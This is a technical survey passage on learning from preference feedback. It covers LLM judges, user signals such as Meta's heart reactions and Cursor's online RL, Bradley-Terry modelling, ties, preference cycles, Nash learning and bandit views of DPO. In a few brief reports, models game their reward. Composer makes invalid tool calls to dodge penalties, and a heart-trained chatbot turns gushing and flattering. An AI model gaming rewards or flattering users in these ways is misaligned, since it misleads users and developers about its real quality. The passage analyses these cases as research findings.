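Developers can also use scarce expert time to improve a cheap judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests this on plans for alignment research. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the policy and the judge. During training, the judge received written comments from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which stood in for the expert, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human specialists.

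### How often do judges agree with people?

On many tasks, an AI judge now agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators and an AI judge decided whether a response broke a particular rule. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used 288 online participants to check an AI judge's preferences between arguments.

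| Study | Judge and people | People and each other |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% agreement | 88.9% agreement |
| *InsightPro* | 0.59 correlation | 0.57 correlation |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 72.0% agreement with the majority | 56.0% agreement between pairs of people |

The strength of the judge matters. In *InsightPro*, the correlation with experts fell to 0.43 for a 27-billion-parameter open model.

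The *STATe-of-Thoughts* figures overstate the judge's lead over people, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's choice. Suppose each person picks the more popular argument with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 56% when p is about 67%. An ordinary participant would therefore match the popular choice about 67% of the time, so the judge's lead is nearer 5 points than 16. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports a fairer test, which left out one participant at a time and checked whether that person or the judge was closer to everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time.

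*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds the same problem in evaluations of judges on software tasks. When human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or beat people. Bai and colleagues' reward model may have had a similar advantage in 2022. It learned from thousands of choices by different workers and agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

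None of these tasks quite matches the one in training, where the two responses come from the same policy and may differ only slightly. Touvron and colleagues tested GPT-4 on helpfulness comparisons between variants of their chat model, and it agreed with the annotators 58.6% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model now, but similar responses are hard for any judge to compare. Meta's reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where the annotator had marked one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible.

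The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Human annotators' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, but an LLM judge with a fixed bias repeats it in every label, and the policy learns it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour responses in certain positions and text that resembles their own. It also cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

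### What users reveal

People who use a product have their own questions and know whether an answer helped. They also produce feedback without payment, though most of it isn't a preference label:

| Signal | What the developer learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumb or heart | The user liked or disliked one response | Whether another response would have been better |
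| Edit | The user preferred the changed version | Whether the original was wrong or just not to the user's taste |
| Acceptance | The user kept a suggestion | Whether the suggestion was correct |
| A/B choice | The user preferred one of two responses | Why, and by how much |

Only the A/B choice produces the pairwise comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model requires. It also takes users the most effort, because they have to read two answers when they wanted one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a website built around such choices, collected about 240,000 votes in its first nine months or so. Developers often use "A/B test" to mean something different, in which each user sees only one version of a model and the developer compares how the groups behave.

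Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message and leave a heart, or "Love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a reward model on this feedback to predict the chance that a response would get a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

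The researchers combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that they had trained on annotators' comparisons. They then gave at least a million prompts to each of three versions of the model. Users left 9.7% more hearts on the version with a small weight on hearts than on the version with no weight, and 28% more on the version with a larger weight. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10.

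The model's tone became noticeably more "bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. When the weight was too high, it began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues thought the smaller weight gave a better balance. More hearts may mean that users were more satisfied, or only that the model had become better at getting users to give them.

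### Retraining several times a day

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses what people do with the model's suggestions. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the 2025 system with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

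0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%.

The update requires suggestions from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which was enough time to collect the data because Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The gain came from showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions.

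In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to catch regressions and releases the result. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These improvements are modest by Cursor's own account, which gives no margin of error.

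Fast collection of this kind depends on heavy traffic and quick responses from users. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects responses to slow as models take on longer tasks and people check on them less often. Feedback would then be less frequent, but each piece should be more informative because the user will be judging finished work. This kind of collection also exposes users to bad versions of the model if the tests miss a problem.

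### Designing the feedback button

Most products ask users for ratings, and the design of the request affects what the ratings mean. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study done with eBay. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features, asked 24 eBay staff to evaluate some of the feedback tools, and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

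Eight of the 40 products had no way to give feedback on the AI. The others almost always had a way to give negative feedback, but options for positive feedback were less common or less detailed. Some accepted positive feedback on their website but not on a phone. A developer comparing approval rates across devices could mistake this design difference for a difference in quality.

Users in the study understood the thumbs icons and preferred them to a five-star scale, but disagreed about what they were rating. Even when a feature produced a single item, some users thought the thumb applied to that item and others thought it applied to the whole feature. Interpretations varied even more when a feature produced both text and product listings. This ambiguity is a serious problem for training, because the reward should go to the response the user was rating.

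Some participants who had to report a harmful response or a technical fault didn't use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons because they took them for a simple vote. They looked for a "report" option or customer support instead. A dataset built only from thumbs ratings could therefore miss some of the worst failures.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs directly below the response, followed by six to eight preset reasons and a box for comments. The reasons and comments should be optional, since people who think they must explain themselves may leave without voting. The form should name the feature it is about, let users select several reasons, and say who will see the feedback and how the company will use it. They also advise keeping the options for bias and harm even if few people choose them.

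The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence is about usability. The researchers didn't train a model on the feedback or test whether the new form produced better labels. The 13 participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay also funded the work and employs two of the four authors.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Feedback from a minority of users can be badly misleading even when there is a lot of it. Suppose 10,000 people read a response, of whom 8,000 are pleased and 2,000 are annoyed. If 1% of the pleased users and 5% of the annoyed ones rate it, the developer receives 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Approval appears to be 44% when it is 80%. With a million readers and the same percentages, the estimate would still be 44% but would seem more certain.

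Meta's heart reactions are a real example of this. Han and colleagues found that they clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. Their reward model treated every response without a heart as a negative example, so a correct answer that the user appreciated but didn't heart counted the same as a bad one. Users also seldom reward refusals, even appropriate ones, so the reward model learned to score refusals lower. Filtering the data barely helped, which left the separate safety reward to counteract this. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a related weakness, and they contributed to the 2025 GPT-4o update that OpenAI judged too flattering.

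People who give feedback may not resemble those who don't. In *Chatbot Arena*, 77% of conversations were in English and about 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries in which different groups ranked the models differently, and average scores hid the preferences of minorities. Hired annotators can also be unrepresentative, as Anthropic's twenty prolific workers show, but a developer can at least choose whom to hire.

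Recording whether programmers accept suggestions avoids part of the difficulty, because every suggestion they see is either accepted or not, even if they don't feel like giving feedback. But Cursor's Tab model gets no such feedback on the suggestions it withholds. If it wrongly learns that programmers dislike a certain kind of edit and stops offering it, they can't correct the mistake by accepting those edits.

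Discarding examples can create the same kind of gap. Composer works by calling tools, such as a command that reads a file, and Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. Cursor now keeps those examples and counts them as failures.

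## How is a person's choice modelled?

The Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores, assumes that each response has a single score. It also assumes that the noise in a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a pair of poems and a pair of proofs with the same gap are equally hard to judge. Finally, it assumes that annotators are alike, so it doesn't matter who made a choice.

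These assumptions are easier to check for chess players or chatbots than for individual responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot on average. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so there are no repeated choices to check against the formula.

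### What the fitted scores mean when the model is wrong

Fitting produces scores even when no set of scores can describe people's choices correctly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that in this case the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data.

Fitting a single score to each response can rank the wrong response first. Suppose annotators compare each pair of three responses equally often and choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. A is preferred to each of the other two, but B has a higher average win rate (64%, compared with 60% for A) because it does so well against C. The fitted scores therefore put B ahead of A by about 0.12. This example comes from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026).

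The result also depends on which model generates the responses. If the policy stops producing C, annotators see only A and B, and their new labels rank A above B. So a reward model can become outdated during training even if it fits all the choices it was trained on as well as scores allow.

### Ties

Many people would like to declare a tie when two responses are about equally good, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't include ties. Chatbot rankings have counted a tie as half a win for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Developers who use DPO often discard pairs of similar responses, as Meta did for Llama 3.

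Statisticians solved the modelling problem decades ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that people can't perceive a gap smaller than some threshold α, which gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − α)))

and the same for B with the sign of the gap reversed. Whatever probability is left over goes to a tie. With α = 1.1, equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter. At a gap of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4% and they tie 25%. Davidson's model of 1970, set to the same tie rate for equal responses, gives 53%, 7% and 39%. It keeps the odds between a win for A and a win for B exactly where Bradley-Terry puts them.

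*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds both models into DPO. For the translation tests, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence. The best and worst by an automatic quality score formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so no person had declared any of the ties. Ordinary DPO had to treat one side of each tied pair as the winner, and it did worse when the tied pairs were included. The tie-aware versions didn't, and their benefit was mostly in avoiding this harm. They also stayed closer to the reference policy, since a tie is evidence that the policy should not change the relative probability of the two responses.

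### Careless and inattentive answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 4 points higher than another should lose only 2% of the time. Real annotators misread and misclick more often than that, even when the choice is obvious. A simple remedy is to assume that a fixed share of choices are random. Christiano and colleagues assumed 10% in 2017, which lowers the winner's chance at a gap of 4 from 98% to 93% and keeps a few mistakes from distorting the scores. Researchers also remove careless judgements before fitting the model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour.

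Xing describes a harder problem, in which the annotator is trying but can't easily see the difference that matters. In his model,

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × true gap

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Suppose there is no default, A is better by 4 because B contains a subtle error, and attention is only 0.1. The log-odds are 0.4 and people choose A 60% of the time. They would do the same if the true gap were 0.4 and they had checked everything. Xing calls the two cases "hard because hidden" and "hard because close", and Bradley-Terry treats both as close.

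Collecting more labels of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the 60%. Equally low attention on every pair shrinks all the scores but keeps their order, whereas uneven attention can reverse the order, as in the example of A, B and C above. Fixing this requires changing the task, for instance by giving annotators more time or help with checking facts. There is some evidence that they need it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators disproportionately skip the later parts of responses, so an error in the last paragraph may hardly affect the labels.

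### People who disagree

Pooling labels from different people can favour a response that is worse on average. Suppose three-quarters of annotators prefer A by a gap of 1, and the rest prefer B by a gap of 5. A wins 55% of all choices, so the fitted gap is 0.2 in A's favour. The average gap is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, in B's favour. The minority's strong preference has little effect because a person can at most choose B every time. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the general result that, with unlimited data, the scores converge on a ranking by average win rate (the Borda rule in voting theory), not by average benefit.

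Whether to aim for average benefit is both a moral and a statistical question, because it requires comparing how much different people care. Using majority voting is also a moral choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and argues that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences rather than mistakes.

One remedy is to fit several sets of scores at once, one for each type of annotator, and estimate how common each type is. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, though it studies the preferences of language models, not people. Another is to predict both an average score and a spread for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains such models on datasets where several annotators judged each pair.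 Neither method can work from vote shares on a single pair, because an even split could mean that the annotators are indifferent or that they form two groups with strong, opposing preferences. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several labels from each person or some measure of how strongly they feel.

### Cycles

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, a 60% win rate means a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so A must score 0.405 above B, and B must score 0.405 above C. A would then score 0.81 above C, which implies that A beats C 69% of the time, but A actually beats C 40% of the time.

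No other scores can reproduce these choices either. Score gaps around any loop add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, but the log-odds here add up to 1.22. Xing shows that scores can reproduce the choices if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. The best-fitting scores here are equal for all three responses, so they predict 50% for every pair. A developer might never notice the poor fit, since the average loss per label rises only from 0.673 to 0.693.

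Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no annotator's own preferences are inconsistent. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 20 rank three responses A, B, C, 20 rank them B, C, A, and 20 rank them C, A, B. The other 40 are indifferent and pick at random. Then 40 of the annotators with a ranking prefer A to B, and on average half of the indifferent ones also pick A, for a total of 60. By the same count, 60 pick B over C and 60 pick C over A.

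How often cycles occur is less clear. Xing found a cyclic pattern in human votes from Chatbot Arena that was too large to be sampling noise. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgements on long answers, the rate of cycles was 4.7% with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2% with Llama 4 and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least three annotators, some majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that every possible ranking, however absurd, has some chance of being a person's true ranking. A single cycle among thousands of mediocre responses would also do little damage, though a cycle among the best responses would matter more.

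Some developers keep the scores and clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds cycles and near-ties and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a trusted reward model. Agreement with a human check was 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labelling alone. This works well if the cycles are mistakes, but it removes real preferences if they come from groups like those above.

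### A policy that no rival beats

The general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and directly estimates the chance that a person would prefer one to the other, without giving each response a score. The only requirement is that the chances of preferring A to B and B to A add up to 100%. Bradley-Terry is a special case of this model.

Without scores, there may be no best response. Munos and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival. They treat training as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when people prefer its response. They seek the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game is symmetrical, no rival can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

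In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to C 60% of the time, and B and C have the same weakness. An equal mix does not. Against a rival that always answers A, its win rate is

⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 40% + ⅓ × 60% = 50%

and the sum is the same against B or C. Any other mix has a weak point. A policy that answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each loses 52.5% of comparisons with C.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to small changes in the population. Suppose A's win rate against B rises from 60% to 62%. A now has the highest fitted score, so a policy that only maximised reward would always answer A, even though most people still prefer C to A. The equilibrium shifts only to 31% A, 31% B and 38% C. But this contrast depends on ignoring the KL penalty. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, ordinary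 RLHF would also stay close to an even mix, with each response between 32% and 35%.

If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always produces it. In the earlier example, the policy would always answer A, although the fitted scores ranked B higher. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy chooses randomly among responses exactly when there is no such winner, and they see this as a way to preserve minority preferences. It does so only in a limited sense, because each user gets a random response rather than the one they would have chosen.

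Munos and colleagues developed an algorithm called Nash-MD to train a language model this way. The current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the first response would win, minus one half and a KL penalty. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, which avoids storing a long series of past models. On a summarisation task with PaLM 2 as the judge, the policy trained against the best blend won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF policy. A policy trained only against itself won 48.9%, and one trained only against the reference policy won 14.8%. The researchers say these results don't show that their approach is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned preference models.

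The game usually penalises both players for moving away from the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with this penalty, the equilibrium keeps every response's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its value under the reference policy, or about 2.7 at β = 1, and uses this to bound regret.

### Cycles from two numbers per response

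A model that could give any pair any probability would need a separate estimate for each pair. The generalised bilinear preference model has more structure. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, a theoretical paper from February, describe each response by a list of numbers, φ, and set

P(A beats B) = μ(φ_A × Θ × φ_B)

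where μ turns any number into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry curve does. Θ is a grid of weights learned from the choices. It is skew-symmetric, which means that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Swapping the responses therefore flips the sign, and the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Two numbers per response are enough to model the cycle. They can be the coordinates of a point on a circle, with A, B and C spaced 120° apart. With the simplest skew-symmetric grid, the product is proportional to the sine of the angle from one response to the next. That angle is the same from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, so all three win rates are equal, and a suitable weight makes them 60%. The same grid also reproduces Bradley-Terry if each response's two numbers are its score and a 1, because the product is then score A minus score B.

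*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses language-model versions that use the same sign-flipping property. Lee and colleagues assume the numbers describing each response are already known and use the model to prove regret bounds.

### How much one comparison reveals

An annotator's choice is most informative about the score gap when the outcome is hardest to predict. Let p be the chance that A wins. As with the reward model's loss, a win for A pulls the estimated gap up by 1 − p, and a loss pulls it down by p. These pulls cancel out on average when the estimate is right. Their average square measures how sharply the data would correct a wrong estimate, and statisticians call it the Fisher information:

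p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The uncertainty in an estimated gap is roughly 1 / √(number of labels × information), which gives the last column below.

| Score gap | Chance that A wins | Information per label | Labels needed to measure the gap to within about ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |

When two responses' scores differ by 5, a label carries about 1/38 as much information as it does when the scores are equal. In about one in 150 such comparisons, the person prefers the lower-scored response. That choice would change the scores a great deal, but nobody can arrange for it to happen.

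A pair can tell us little even when annotators are equally likely to choose either response, as with near-duplicates such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." When a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, the information from a comparison depends on both how uncertain the outcome is and how much the two responses differ in those features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) therefore recommends comparisons that cover a wide range of differences, with outcomes that are not too certain.

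Inattention further weakens the case for choosing pairs that split people evenly. In Xing's model, a choice provides attention² × p(1 − p) of information about the true gap. At an attention of 0.1, an evenly split pair provides 0.0025, less than a fully examined pair with a gap of 5. Choosing uncertain pairs can therefore favour pairs that annotators can't judge.

### Richer signals

Annotators can provide more than a choice, at some extra cost.

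| Signal | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good a response is on its own | People use the scale differently |
| Ranking of several responses | Many pairs from one sitting | More reading, and the pairs overlap |
| Strength of preference | Which choices were clear | One more decision, often an unstable one |
| Response time | How strong the preference was, without asking | Little to record, but hard to interpret |
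| Gaze or mouse movements | Which parts the annotator read | Special equipment or a slower interface |

Of the signals discussed here, only ratings can show that both responses are bad. The evidence on whether ratings are less reliable than comparisons is mixed. De Langis and colleagues cite earlier work in which comparisons varied less between annotators than ratings did, and a 2025 study that found the two about equally reliable.

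Rankings save reading time, but they contain less information than independent choices on every pair would. Nine responses form 36 pairs but can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about as much as 18 or 19 independent fifty-fifty choices. A ranking also forces each annotator to be consistent, so it can't reveal a cycle in one person's preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual model, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends it to ties.

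Strength of preference helps to identify unstable choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for testing models, which makes sense because a test needs reliable answers. Filtering training data this way would remove the close pairs, which are the most informative about the score gap if the annotator is paying attention.

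Response time could show how strong a preference is without asking the person. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence that drifts towards one of two thresholds, faster when the preference is stronger. If you ignore the times, this drift-diffusion model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains. But the times remain informative even when the choice is almost certain. When the gap between two responses' scores grows from 5 to 10, the chance that the person picks the higher-scoring one rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%, while the average decision time halves, from 39% to 20% of the time for an evenly matched pair.

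This is how Echenique and colleagues recover the average preference of a divided group, even when each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. They assume that everyone has the same threshold, and their real data come from people choosing between payments at different times. Judging two long responses is different, because annotators spend most of the time reading. Still, de Langis and colleagues found that annotators agreed less when reading times were longer, which fits the theory. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, though recording them would take almost no effort.

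Gaze is the most expensive signal and has the weakest evidence. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added gaze features to reward models and raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. They used a separate model to predict from the text how long a reader would look at each word, without tracking anyone's eyes, so the features contained no information about the annotators who made the choices. The test sets were also small, with 416 and 364 examples.

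Real recordings of how people read the responses they compare are scarce. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people reading pairs of responses to 360 prompts. As a cheaper substitute, de Langis and colleagues blurred the text and had 300 online participants reveal it with the mouse, at $3 for ten pairs. Participants re-read something in 54% of trials, most often the response they went on to choose, and re-reading was associated with higher agreement. Such records could show a developer whether an annotator had reached the paragraph containing the error, which the label alone can't show.

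## What kind of decision problem is producing a response?

A model that writes a 100-token response makes one decision if the whole response counts as the choice, and 100 decisions if each token does. Researchers use both descriptions. The single-decision version comes from bandit theory and suits questions about which responses to show an annotator. The token-by-token version comes from reinforcement learning and helps explain which part of a response led to the label.

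### The whole response as one action

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and learns only about the machine they play. Each coin can go into the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or into one that might be better (exploration). In a contextual bandit, the gambler gets some information, called the context, before each choice, and the best machine depends on it. For a language model, the prompt is the context and each possible response corresponds to a machine, which theorists call an arm or an action.

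A bandit problem assumes that a choice has no effect on the situations that follow. Producing a response fits this assumption because the next prompt comes from another user, whatever the model answered. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that relying on immediate feedback makes bandit algorithms simpler than algorithms for long chains of consequences, and that they need less computation. The bandit description also fits the labels, because annotators usually judge complete responses. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective and the original derivation of DPO both come from this formulation. But it treats each response as a single choice, so it can't be used to identify which words the annotator liked.

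### Each token as an action

A Markov decision process describes a series of choices. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In the token-level version in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

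The next state is the current text with the chosen token added. If the text is "The capital of" and the model picks "France", the next state is always "The capital of France". In robotics, by contrast, the same motor command can leave an arm in slightly different places. In text generation, the only randomness is in which prompt arrives and which tokens the policy picks. Xie and colleagues rely on these deterministic transitions in their theory of exploration.

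Ordinary RLHF mixes the two formulations. The reward model scores a complete response, as in a bandit, but PPO treats each token as an action. Apart from the KL penalty, every token before the last has a reward of zero, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to the final score. It does this with a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given state.

### The value function inside a DPO model

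DPO has no separate value function, but Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy itself contains the same information. For the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty,

β × ln(policy probability of a token / reference probability) = token's reward + value after it − value before it

Suppose a model is summarising a post about a job offer. The reference policy is equally likely to give the salary correctly as "38k" or wrongly as "250k". A finished summary is scored based only on the salary, with 2 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With β = 1, the value is 2 after the right salary and 0 after the wrong one. Before the salary, it is ln(0.5 × e² + 0.5) = 1.43.

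The best policy writes the right figure 88% of the time. Its log-ratio for that token is ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.57, which equals the rise in value from 1.43 to 2. For the wrong figure, the log-ratio is −1.43. Later tokens don't change the value, so their log-ratios are zero and their probabilities stay the same. Although the annotator judged the whole summary, the policy changes only at the token that determined the judgement.

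The sum of the log-ratios from the start of a response to a given token equals the value of the text so far minus the value at the prompt. Over the whole response, the sum equals the final score minus the value at the prompt. The prompt's value is the β ln Z term in the original DPO derivation, and it cancels in the same way when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The token-level derivation therefore gives the same training loss, provided both responses are complete.

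Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a real model assigns credit this way. They took a correct summary like the one above, changed "38k" to "250k" and "entry level" to "management", and calculated each token's log-ratio under a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model. The log-ratios of the altered words stood out, and those of the other words barely changed. This qualitative check on a handful of summaries shows that DPO can assign credit but doesn't measure how reliably it does so.

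The token-level view also helps explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response. The log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, averaged over the reference policy's responses, equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before starting DPO, which makes those responses typical of its output. Their average log-ratio then has to fall as training moves the policy away from the reference. In experiments without this fine-tuning, the average showed little trend.

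### Choosing two at a time

Most bandit theory assumes the learner sees a numerical payoff, which a preference label doesn't provide. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) addresses the same difficulty in search engines. A click is a poor measure of how good a page of results is, partly because people tend to click whatever is near the top. But if the engine mixes results from two ranking methods into one list, clicks can show which method people prefer. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won.

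Their algorithm keeps a current ranking method, makes a slightly altered copy and compares the two. If the copy wins, the algorithm moves the current method a small step toward it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same framework to language models, with the prompt as the context and a comparison between two responses as the duel.

Regret measures what the learner loses by showing options other than the best one. Yue and Joachims define it for each round as

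regret = (P(best beats first) − ½) + (P(best beats second) − ½)

and add it up over all rounds. Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the learner shows the two weaker ones. Under Bradley-Terry, the best response would beat them 73% and 82% of the time, so the regret is 0.23 + 0.32 = 0.55. Showing the best response twice has no regret.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, calls this strong regret. It also defines weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options and would be 0.23 here. Weak regret suits a user who loses nothing by ignoring the worse answer. Liu and colleagues use scores instead of probabilities. They define regret as the best score minus the average score of the two options shown, which is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 in this example.

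If a learner keeps making the same mistakes, its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Yue and Joachims prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than T to the power ¾. With sixteen times as many rounds, the upper bound on total regret is eight times as high, so the bound on average regret per round halves.

### What is the label for?

A developer might want good answers for users while the model is learning, a good policy at the end of training, or a reward model that is accurate on every kind of response, including bad ones. The best pair of responses to label is different in each case.

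Suppose a learner has three responses to one prompt. It has many labels on response A and knows that its score is 1. Response B is newer, with a 40% chance of scoring 2 and a 60% chance of scoring 0. Response C is certainly worse than A, but its score is equally likely to be 0.5 or −4. The table shows the regret for each pair and the expected information from one label, calculated with Bradley-Terry. Regret is in units of score, and one bit is the information in the answer to a fifty-fifty question.

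| Pair shown | Expected regret | Information about which response is best | Information about all the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.40 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| A and C | 1.78 | 0 bits | 0.20 bits |
| B and C | 1.88 | 0.06 bits | 0.31 bits |

Showing A without asking for a comparison is best for the next user. But if B is really better, the product would then keep giving everyone the weaker answer. Comparing A with B adds only 0.1 to the regret per round, which is worthwhile if many users are still to come. A developer who cares only about the final policy can ignore regret, but should also compare A with B. For training an accurate reward model, the most useful pair is B and C, even though it is the worst pair to show a user. C's exact score doesn't affect which response is best, but it would matter if the developer later used the reward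 model to judge poor text.

Liu and colleagues match the first two goals to two ways of collecting labels. A product that learns from its users has to keep both responses good because people rely on them. Paid annotators can read bad responses without harm, so the developer only needs to keep the number of labels down. They tested this with a reward model in place of human annotators. Picking two promising responses gave the best answers during learning, and picking the most uncertain pair gave the worst. The most uncertain pairs produced a better final policy than two promising responses did, but the best method paired a promising response with one chosen for uncertainty.

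The same conflict appears in the older theory. Yue, Broder and colleagues point out that efficient methods for finding the best item by noisy comparison penalize every comparison equally. Such methods make many comparisons involving items far from the best, which is fine in a laboratory test but not in a search engine whose users see the results.

### Four ways to explore

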